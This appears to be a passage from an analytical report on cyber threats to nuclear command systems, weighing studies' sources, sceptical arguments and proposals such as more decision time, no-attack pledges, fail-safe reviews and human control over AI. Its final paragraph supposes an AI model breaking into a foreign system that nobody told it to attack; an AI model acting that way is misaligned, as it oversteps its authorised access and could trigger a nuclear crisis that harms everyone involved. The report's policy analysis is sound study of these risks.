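The judgement about false warnings is more informative, but the studies agree on it less than they seem to. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rate a forged launch order as their least credible case, and Acton worries mainly about leaders who misread an attack, but Unal and Lewis decline to rank the dangers. The phrase "lost confidence" also obscures a disagreement, because in Gartzke and Lindsay's worst case the victim is too confident. The best argument for this judgement is the practical one that creating doubt is much easier than forging a launch order.

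The studies agree that technology can't solve the problem, but this gives little support to any particular policy because they recommend different ones. Unal and Lewis wrote that reducing cyber risk in this field "is actually about nuclear risk reduction". Lindsay attributed the dangers more to organisations and incentives than to the age of the computers. The Defense Science Board called a purely defensive approach "a failed strategy" and concluded that the United States needed stronger offensive cyber forces, while the NTI wanted leaders to have more time to decide.

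### A small field

Acton, Futter and Lin all belonged to the NTI's study group, so where their books and articles agree with its conclusions, they do not count as three more independent opinions. The NTI report includes a statement by Lin that cyber threats make changes in nuclear posture necessary, which is very close to the report's main argument. The report also cites a 2014 paper by Richard Danzig, another member of the group, for its advice that governments should assume an intruder may already be inside. James Cartwright, the former commander of American nuclear forces, was also a member. He gave his 2015 warning about the command system as chairman of a commission for Global Zero, a disarmament group that Bruce Blair helped to found.

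Chatham House and SIPRI have links as well. The October 2025 report by Su and colleagues lists Patricia Lewis as a member of SIPRI's governing board, although SIPRI states that the board is not responsible for the views in its publications. Wilfred Wan, who co-wrote that report, helped edit the 2017 volume containing the first version of the Chatham House study, and Unal and Lewis thank him for his comments on the second version.

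The authors also cite one another. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite Lewis on the false alarm of 1980 (from a Chatham House report she co-wrote) and on the possibility of false alerts (from an article of hers), and Blair on the missiles that went offline in 2010. Unal and Lewis cite Gartzke and Lindsay on American operations against North Korean missiles. Su and colleagues take their definition of strategic stability from a chapter by Acton. The same few events recur across the studies: the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, the 2010 fault, Stuxnet and the reported sabotage in North Korea.

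It is not improper for the studies to share contributors. Few people understand both nuclear command and computer security, so anyone assembling a panel would invite many of the same people. Members of the NTI's group also kept their own views. Futter, for example, still argues that cyber threats complicate old problems without transforming them.

Overlap between the studies reduces how much their agreement should persuade an outsider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers would call the danger serious 80 per cent of the time if it is serious, and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is serious should raise that to 67 per cent after one study that calls it serious, and to 97 per cent after five independent studies that do. If the five overlap so much that they count as only two independent studies, the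 figure should be 80 per cent. If the researchers would have called the danger serious whatever they found, it should stay at 50 per cent.

Some support comes from outside this circle. Gartzke and Lindsay did not belong to the NTI's group and doubt most warnings about cyberwar, so their concern about nuclear command is stronger evidence. The Chinese specialists who worked with the Carnegie Endowment and the Russians who met the NTI's team also accepted that the danger was real, although they said little about their own countries' systems. But the three Russian experts who told Carnegie in 2017 that the central command links were probably safe are just as independent.

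### Where three claims came from

Some of the most striking claims in this literature come from a single source, and three of them became stronger as researchers repeated them.

Unal and Lewis write that Minuteman silos, which hold the American land-based missiles, are believed to be "particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks". Their source is *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, an opinion article that Blair wrote for the New York Times in March 2017. Blair says that after an improperly installed circuit card caused the 2010 fault, President Obama told investigators to look for similar weaknesses. According to officials involved, whom Blair doesn't name, the investigators found that the silos' internet connections could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair.

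Blair's article describes, in the past tense, a weakness that would have disabled missiles, not launched them. It doesn't say that silos are more vulnerable than submarines, bombers or other systems. Later in their paper, Unal and Lewis attribute the same finding to "a report issued by the Obama administration", but their footnote leads back to Blair, who mentions an investigation but no published report. A reader could easily count one newspaper article as two sources.

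Blair had been a launch officer and had studied nuclear command for decades, so his account deserves some weight. He also campaigned with Global Zero, which a note under another reprint, his *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, describes as "a group opposed to nuclear weapons". His account is reasonable evidence that investigators once found a serious flaw, but poor evidence about the silos today.

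The article contains a more alarming story, which Blair says he learned from interviews with military officials. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a weakness that could have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine for sending launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected order without confirmation from a second source. If Blair's account is accurate, this is a much better example than the silos, because the flaw lay in NC3 itself. It also shows that the navy limited the danger once it knew about the flaw.

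The second claim concerns Patriot air-defence missiles, which carry no nuclear warheads. Unal and Lewis write that German Patriots in Turkey "were reported to have been hacked in 2015", and cite two technology news sites. Behörden Spiegel, a German newspaper for civil servants, first reported that the missile system had carried out unexplained commands in late 2014 or early 2015. The Local's *'Hackers' give orders to German missile battery* (2015) was one of the English-language reports that spread the story.

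The evidence that German Patriot missiles had been hacked was very thin. In *Has Germany's Patriot missile system been hacked?*, an article for the broadcaster DW, Abbany (2015) reported that the German defence ministry had looked into the claim, found nothing to support it and thought such a breach extremely unlikely. Behörden Spiegel's editor insisted he had a source in the armed forces, but said the Patriots took up only four or five lines of a longer article. Sandro Gaycken, a computer security specialist who had advised the German government, told Abbany he had heard that the incident didn't happen, although he thought such an attack was possible.

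Unal and Lewis do say "reported", but they don't mention the ministry's denial, which had been public for more than two years. In an online guide to international cyber law, van Benthem and Lahmann's *Alleged hacking of Patriot missiles (2014-2015)* does report the denial. For the claim itself, it cites Unal and Lewis's paper and Computerworld, one of the two sites that paper had relied on, so both citations lead back to the same few lines in Behörden Spiegel. The incident is too doubtful to count as evidence, especially about nuclear weapons.

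The third claim has a much better source. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer quote the Defense Science Board's finding that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. The board had good grounds for this finding. Small teams of Pentagon testers, using tools anyone could download, had disrupted military exercises so badly that the organisers usually had to start again without the cyberattack, and in 2008 an infected flash drive had compromised classified military networks.

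The Defense Science Board's main finding about nuclear weapons was that nobody had fully tested most of the systems against the most capable attackers. A 2007 air force study had covered only part of the question for land-based missiles. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer go a little too far in citing the board for the conclusion that the government can no longer assure that nuclear weapons systems will always work as designed, because an untested system may turn out to be secure. The board asked the Pentagon to find out whether the systems were secure. It expected deterrence to remain viable for the foreseeable future because only a few states could mount such attacks, those states had a lot to lose, and the United States would probably be able to identify the attacker.

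The board also had some ties to the NTI. James Gosler, who co-chaired the task force, and Melissa Hathaway, who briefed it in 2011, both later joined the NTI's study group. Several members of the task force worked for defence contractors, which stood to gain from new spending on security. Still, the task force's findings drew on tests that the think tanks could not have carried out.

Later evidence supports the general finding. In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of weapons systems under development, mostly without anyone noticing. The report did not name the systems. Both sets of tests show that American weapons can have serious flaws that their owners don't know about, but neither shows how well the nuclear forces would resist an attack.

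### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that the people with the best information express the least worry in public. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called the command system "assured and effective", and the US Defense Department, which produced it, had access to classified assessments that the think tanks could not see.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that such an assurance is at best true at one point in time. Engineers install new equipment and attackers find new methods, so a system that passed an inspection in January may have a serious flaw by June. Officials also have a reason to sound confident, because admitting that their country's deterrent might fail would weaken it.

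However, old warnings are weak evidence about the present, just as old assurances are. The Defense Science Board finished collecting information in August 2012, six years before the NTI published its report, and the silo flaw Blair described dates from around 2010. The Pentagon may have repaired many of these weaknesses by 2018. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call the board's view "more realistic" than the official one, but they had no newer evidence about nuclear systems to support this.

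Another sceptical argument is that nobody has disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledged this themselves in September 2018, and it still seems to be true in late 2026 if "disclosed" means confirmed by a government. The reported American interference with North Korean missiles would count under the NTI's definition, which includes delivery systems, but the US government has never confirmed it. In December 2020 the US energy department said that intruders had reached its business networks, including some at the National Nuclear Security Administration. Hackers breached that agency again in 2025 through a flaw in widely used Microsoft software. As far as officials have said, neither intrusion reached a weapon or a classified system.

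The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that disruptive attacks are rare, because an operation that disabled a squadron of missiles for a week, or sent bomber crews to their aircraft, would be difficult to keep secret for long. It is much weaker evidence about hidden access. The Defense Science Board describes a Soviet operation, which the Americans named Gunman, that began in the late 1970s. Soviet intelligence altered 16 typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, and received everything staff typed on them. The United States learned of it only through a tip from another country's intelligence service, and did not declassify the details until decades later.

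The sceptics' best argument is probably that these systems are hard to attack. Browne told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that American nuclear systems are separate from the public internet. The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers. The lowest two mainly use known flaws, the middle two can discover new ones, and the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The board's only examples of the top group were the United States, China and Russia. Lindsay adds that close monitoring and counterintelligence may give the defender the advantage when the target is complex and valuable.

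This makes it unlikely that a terrorist group could reach the centre of a nuclear command system, and the early Chatham House warnings about small groups look exaggerated. AI may since have helped weaker attackers find new flaws, but they would still need a way in. The evidence is less reassuring about states, because the three countries in the board's top group have most of the world's nuclear weapons and are each other's main rivals. The board's expectation that they would hold back also applies mostly to a deliberate, devastating attack, and much less to the danger Acton describes, in which a state only wants to spy but its victim fears something worse.

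Isolating a system from networks also does not fully protect it. The typewriters in Moscow were bugged even though they had no network connection, and an infected drive carried the 2008 intrusion into classified systems. Both were spying operations, though, and controlling a weapon at a chosen moment is much harder than copying documents.

Lindsay accepts most of the sceptical case but still thinks the subject deserves attention, because a nuclear war would do so much harm that "every risk factor matters". Sceptics can fairly answer that this is true of every imaginable cause of nuclear war, and that governments have to choose which to deal with first. Lindsay's argument is a good reason to investigate the cyber risk, but it isn't evidence that this risk is larger than, say, the risk from ordinary equipment faults.

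On present evidence, the sceptics have the better argument about hacked launches and non-state attackers. But they have not shown that the warning systems are safe, because neither official assurances nor the lack of publicly known incidents can establish that.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from the tests that the Defense Science Board found missing in 2013. A skilled team, independent of the system's operators, would try to interfere with a complete chain from the sensors to the launch crews, using realistic copies of the equipment where a live test would be dangerous. If the team caused as much disruption as testers did in the conventional exercises, the sceptics would have to abandon most of their argument. If it spent years trying and reached only the outer networks, those who consider the systems vulnerable should reconsider.

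The board warned that testers can't certify a system as safe against undiscovered flaws. They could report only that a particular team, with a certain amount of time and money, had not found a way in. That would be stronger evidence if the testers had the skills of a foreign intelligence service and the freedom to tamper with suppliers.

Governments would keep the details secret, but they could publish totals without helping an attacker much. Useful figures would include the number of attempted intrusions, the share that defenders noticed and the number of serious flaws still open a year later. The Government Accountability Office has published findings of this kind without naming the systems.

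Records of false alarms would help test the claim that false warnings are the main danger. Senators Hart and Goldwater published the number of warning conferences for 1979 and early 1980. A modern version could give separate totals for faults, human error, suspected interference and unexplained alarms. The NTI's first scenario would look more likely if unexplained alarms were becoming more common or reaching more senior officers before anyone caught them, and less likely if officers identified nearly all false alarms within a minute or two.

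It would also help to know how officers respond to a careful forgery, which the accidents of 1980 and 1983 can't show. Trainers could include false data in an exercise without telling participants which part was false, and compare the results with those for an ordinary malfunction.

Hidden access is the hardest part to study. Outsiders know about Canopy Wing only through Cold War espionage, and similar evidence about present-day operations may not appear for decades. If archives showed that a state had secretly disabled part of a rival's command system, historians could check whether that state's leaders took greater risks in a crisis, as Gartzke and Lindsay predict.

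More break-ins at contractors' office networks would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides already expect them. More assurances from ministers would also do little, as would more workshops at which many of the same specialists agreed that an attack was plausible.

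## What the studies recommend and what governments have done

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer ended their 2018 report with nine recommendations, the fullest list in this literature. They called the list a starting point and acknowledged that the United States had already begun some of the work. Most later proposals, from SIPRI and from groups of American, Russian and Chinese specialists, develop the same ideas. Governments have done more on measures they could carry out alone and in secret than on those that would require them to trust a rival or give up a military option.

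### More time to decide

Since better computer security can't rule out interference with a warning of attack, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that giving leaders more time to decide may be the only way to compensate. They asked the military to design options that would provide that time but still allow effective retaliation, with procedures for confirming or refuting a warning.

One option is to lower alert levels, for example by storing warheads, or some other vital part, away from the missiles so that crews would need hours or days to launch. President George H. W. Bush set a partial precedent in September 1991, when he took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later, and neither leader waited for a treaty. But the American missiles were already due for retirement, so Bush gave up little.

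Critics worry about a race to restore the missiles in a crisis. If one country needs 6 hours to make its missiles ready and its rival needs 24, the faster country could have an 18-hour advantage. The slower one would therefore want to start early, which would look like preparing for war. The danger is smaller if both sides take about equally long, or if both have submarines that could retaliate in the meantime. The objection is serious for a country that relies mainly on land-based missiles.

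Leaders can also change their launch plans without altering the missiles. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch on warning in its planning but to keep the ability to do it. An instruction like this can't start a race to put missiles back on alert, since none have been taken off. But rivals can't verify it, and a president under pressure could disregard it within minutes.

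By late 2026 no nuclear-armed state had lowered its alert level because of the cyber threat, and China was moving toward a higher one. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes nuclear-armed states as responding to the growing dangers with more deterrence instead of cooperation.

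### "Decide under attack"

The NTI's study group also debated the more unusual idea that the president could order delayed retaliation on hearing of an incoming attack. The forces would carry out the order only after a set time, such as ten hours. The order might also depend on a further condition, such as confirmation that a nuclear attack had happened and who was responsible.

Supporters argued that the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. They also argued that the order would strengthen deterrence, because retaliation for a real attack would follow even if the president had died.

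Opponents feared that a delayed order would be easier to give, so a president might give one on weaker evidence. The order might be hard to cancel, and if it leaked, another country might attack first. Some members disliked the idea that weapons could be used after the only person entitled to order their use was dead or unable to act. That would raise legal questions and rule out a response in proportion to the actual attack.

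Whether the option reduces the danger depends on how often presidents would use it and how reliably they could cancel it. Suppose a president who can only launch at once or wait would launch on 5 per cent of false warnings. With the delayed option, the president never launches at once but gives a delayed order on 40 per cent of false warnings. If one cancellation in 20 fails, the chance of a mistaken launch falls to 2 per cent. If the president gives the order on 80 per cent of false warnings and one cancellation in ten fails, the chance rises to 8 per cent.

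After ten hours everyone would know whether missiles had landed, but the president might be unable to cancel the order, because a cyberattack that caused the false warning might also have damaged the communications needed to cancel it. The old conflict between ensuring that weapons work and preventing mistaken launches would remain if the forces instead required a second message before firing, because an attacker could then prevent retaliation by cutting the links.

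The delay also has a drawback that the NTI's summary of the debate omits. In a real attack, missiles in silos might not survive for ten hours, so the retaliation would have to come mainly from submarines and any bombers that had escaped. A president who accepted that could wait for the attack to land before ordering anything. The main advantage of the delayed order is that it would still stand if the president were killed, but a clear line of succession could provide much of the same protection with less risk. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer concluded that the option needed more study, and no government has publicly adopted it.

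### A pledge not to attack nuclear command

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also wanted states to agree not to use cyber weapons against one another's nuclear weapons systems. The American and Russian specialists who met before the invasion of Ukraine made a similar proposal. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes them as saying that governments could make mutual commitments in "various political or legal formats", so a formal treaty would not be needed. Specialists from the United States and China disagreed about such a promise in 2021.

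A promise not to attack nuclear command systems is hard to draft because some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If the promise covers these satellites, each side gives up valuable targets in a conventional war and gains a reason to move more conventional traffic onto protected satellites. If it excludes them, the equipment that an enemy is most likely to attack remains unprotected.

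Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer accept that such an agreement would be difficult to reach and "essentially impossible to verify". Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but to look for hostile code they would need access to the networks that each government most wants to hide.

They still thought a norm, a shared expectation about how states behave, would be useful. Officials at every level would learn that an operation against nuclear systems could be catastrophic, and some would hold back. This seems right even for a government that doubts its rivals' promises, since it still has an interest in stopping its own hackers from starting a crisis.

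They also argue that if most states kept to the norm, the victim of an attack could more readily assume that a non-state group was responsible, and so avoid retaliating against a rival. The effect would probably be small. If states were behind nine in ten intrusions and the norm persuaded them to give up two-thirds of theirs, they would still be behind three in four of the remaining intrusions. The assumption could also help a state that broke the norm avoid blame. AI may increase non-state groups' share of attacks, which would strengthen the argument somewhat, but few of these groups could get into a nuclear command system.

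Governments have agreed on narrower rules. In a 1971 agreement with no expiry date, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording is broad enough to include a cyberattack. The agreement gives a worried government a reason to call its rival, but it doesn't forbid interference. New START did ban interference with the satellites and other means that each side used to verify the treaty, but that ban ended with the treaty in February 2026.

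No nuclear-armed states are known to have agreed not to attack nuclear command by cyber means. The day before the NTI published the American and Russian specialists' proposals in September 2023, the Pentagon released a summary of a new cyber strategy. Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon planned to use cyber operations to "limit, frustrate, or disrupt" adversaries' activities short of war, though it also promised to pay attention to how adversaries perceived its operations. A government that wants more freedom to act in cyberspace is unlikely to accept new limits, though this doesn't mean that the Pentagon planned to attack nuclear command.

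### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

Because a promise about shared systems is hard to write, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggested that countries could instead agree to separate their nuclear systems from their conventional ones and warn that any attack on a nuclear system would have serious consequences. The American and Russian specialists saw the replacement of old equipment as an opportunity for governments to make clear which systems had a nuclear role and isolate them from civilian networks and conventional forces.

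Separation would make an attack easier to interpret, but it costs more and could make a network with few hubs a more tempting target. It is also hard to be sure that separation is complete. If each of the American system's roughly 250 components had only a 1 per cent chance of an undiscovered link to a conventional network, there would be about a 92 per cent chance of at least one such link. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rightly say that governments would have to keep looking for unintended connections long after signing the agreement.

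American policy seems to be heading the other way. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of the American nuclear forces, who in October 2024 welcomed the potential of AI for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". The commander may have meant joint planning more than shared networks, but planners who want to combine the two kinds of force will usually want them to exchange data.

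The case for separation is strongest for new equipment. Engineers can give a new early-warning satellite a single job at the design stage, though this means paying for a second satellite to do the other job. Separating a network that has grown over decades would take years and might create new faults.

### Resilience and supply chains

Resilience means that a system keeps working, or recovers quickly, after part of it fails. Its main purpose is to avoid common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several components at once. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend using different kinds of components within and between systems, keeping some non-digital equipment, making systems simpler, protecting satellites better and testing more parts. They also want faster detection of intruders. Unal and Lewis call for several layers of security and a requirement that contractors report intrusions.

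Using more than one supplier makes a force more likely to receive some tampered parts. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of delivering them. A force that buys everything from one company has a 5 per cent chance that all its parts are bad. Splitting its orders between two companies cuts that chance to 1 in 400, but raises the chance of receiving some bad parts to nearly 10 per cent. This is much better for weapons that must be able to retaliate. However, it also makes the discovery of some malicious code more likely, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think such a discovery in a crisis could itself be dangerous.

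Non-digital back-ups are hard to hack, but somebody has to make their spare parts and train crews to use them. If crews never practise with a back-up, it may fail even without a cyberattack.

The NTI authors expected some attacks to succeed anyway, so they wanted the government to maintain a group of experts in both computer security and nuclear weapons, including people it could recall at short notice. They also wanted regular reviews of how a cyberattack could help thieves reach a weapon. They considered the bombs that the United States stored, and still stores, in Europe "uniquely vulnerable" to this combination of cyberattack and theft.

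The US government has made more progress on resilience than on any other proposal. In December 2017, Congress passed a law requiring the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command together every year. The law also asked for a plan for a Strategic Cybersecurity Program to help protect nuclear and other important systems. At the time, the navy and the air force were each spending about $500 million on improvements to strategic command. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that cybersecurity was only one of several aims of that work, so the figures don't show how much was spent on cybersecurity.

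Outsiders can't tell how well any of this has worked. The yearly assessments are secret, and the commanders who make them are responsible for the forces and networks they assess. The spending shows that the government takes the problem seriously, but a large modernisation programme can add new digital weaknesses faster than engineers remove old ones.

Even successful repairs may worry a rival. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that stability could suffer if one country secures its systems much better than others do. A country that trusted its own command system and knew that its rival did not might take more risks. The better response is to talk to the rival, and perhaps share basic security methods, rather than leave known flaws in place.

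### Hotlines and talks

The NTI wanted the United States to begin with talks with Russia on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, including attacks by third parties, and then to include other countries, with China as a priority. It also suggested that armed forces cooperate on early warning to reduce the risk of a false alarm. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents had agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches, but it never opened.

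Talks require few resources and little commitment from governments, but the usual complaint is that they stop when governments most need them. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

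Hotlines can fail in the same way. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, so a more secure line would not have helped. A government that expects to be at a disadvantage in a crisis may also see some value in not answering, because a rival that can't be sure what will happen next will be more careful.

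The American and Russian specialists made six recommendations. According to Common Dreams, they stressed steps that each country could take alone and ideas that governments could take up once relations improved. They also wanted both countries to include cyber risks to nuclear weapons in any future arms control. Relations had not improved enough by the time New START expired, and Washington and Moscow have not agreed on a successor.

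On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but their statement set out no steps for managing nuclear dangers. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

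The meeting was still the first of its kind, and the Arms Control Association noticed a small change in China's position. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their arsenals before it will negotiate. Cyber threats to nuclear command would suit the new dialogue fairly well, because the three countries could discuss them without agreeing on how many warheads each may have. Nothing in reports of the summit suggests that the leaders raised the subject.

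Chinese and American officials have made more specific plans for crisis communication. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed the results of Xi's September visit to Washington in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). According to the list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

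### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of a state's nuclear systems for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. It needs no agreement with a rival and no foreign inspectors, so a government can order one even when relations are bad.

The best-known example began in 1990, when the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, appointed a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Sam Nunn, then a senator and later a co-chair of the NTI, had pressed for it. The committee finished in 1992, and most of its work remained secret. In the years that followed, reportedly on the committee's advice, the navy fitted coded locks to the launch systems of its missile submarines to guard against unauthorised launch.

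Nearly thirty years later, Congress ordered another review in the defence law of December 2021, which required the Pentagon to arrange an independent assessment of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that collates warnings of attack. The Biden administration confirmed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would carry this out. No findings appear to have been published, so outsiders don't know which weaknesses the reviewers found or whether anyone has repaired them.

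No other nuclear-armed state appears to have announced a comparable review, though some may have held one in secret. All of them presumably inspect their own weapons, but people who inspect a system they run are less likely to question its basic design.

Independent review is hard to arrange even in the United States, because most people with the necessary clearances have helped build or operate the system. Publishing a summary with totals instead of details would partly remedy this.

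In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews, covering AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams argues that earlier reviews rested on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. She adds that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

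A review team could include both kinds of expert, and its first job would be to find out where AI is already in use. That would be valuable in itself, because AI outside NC3 can also affect nuclear decisions. Timing the reviews is harder, because if a supplier updated a program every month, a review every five years would examine only one version in 60. The reviewers would have to assess both the current version and how the armed forces test each update.

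### Rules for AI in nuclear command

SIPRI's researchers have proposed common standards for military AI, more thorough testing and greater openness about how governments use it. A standard might set how reliable a warning program must be before officers may depend on it. Testers could try the program on corrupted data and unfamiliar events. Governments could tell one another which nuclear tasks they would never give to AI.

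Secrecy limits all of this. A government that published its test results might show an enemy how to fool the software, but without the results other countries couldn't check a claim that the software had passed. Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI than about most nuclear arms control. Much of the technology comes from private companies, so some of the standards and testing methods are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Perry World House also argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. That is plausible for NC3, where certification takes a long time, but less so for the software that analysts and planners use.

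Governments have mainly promised to maintain human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2022 promise is broader because it covers "informing" a decision, which includes detecting and assessing an attack, where AI is most likely to have a role. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from AI would not have broken it. Whether the 2022 promise would prevent this depends on what counts as involvement, since an officer who approves every warning from the software without checking it is involved but adds little protection.

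These were political statements that nobody can verify, and Russia has not joined either one. Perry World House writes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) mainly argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle into practical safeguards, which is the right next step. For example, a government could promise that officers would always see the satellite and radar readings separately before any software combined them.

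Meanwhile, the use of AI is growing. Kimball quotes a March 2026 statement in which the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "now integral" to Strategic Command's work because it helps interpret very large amounts of data. Using AI this way is compatible with the promises of human control over a launch.

After the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention nuclear weapons. If his account is accurate, this latest promise covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement did, but is less clear about what either country has to do.

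None of the promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons addresses AI-assisted cyberattacks. An attacker could use AI to break into a warning system and plant a convincing false report, and a president could then order a launch based on it.

| Measure | AI-assisted cyberattack | AI in warning or launch decisions |
|---|---|---|
| More decision time | Helps with false warnings | Helps with false warnings |
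| No-attack pledge | Helps if states keep it | Does not address it |
| Separate systems | Removes some routes in | Does not address it |
| Resilience and supply-chain checks | Addresses it directly | Helps if the back-ups don't use the same AI |
| Hotlines and talks | Can limit the consequences | Can limit the consequences |
| Fail-safe reviews | Can cover it | Can cover it |
| SIPRI's standards and testing | Mainly attacks on the AI itself | Addresses it directly |
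| Human-control promises | Do not address it | Address only this |

AI-assisted hacking still mostly exploits familiar weaknesses, so the older proposals, most of which predate the recent advances in AI, do more to counter it than the promises that mention AI.

The September 2026 summit may have produced one exception. China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, though the Chinese statement gave few details. Neither the Chinese list of results nor the ABC report mentions control over nuclear launches.

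The channel could help Washington explain quickly if an American AI model broke into a Chinese system nobody had told it to attack, though Beijing might not believe the explanation. The published accounts don't say what counts as an AI incident, which officials would answer a call, or whether the channel would be open to either country's nuclear commanders.
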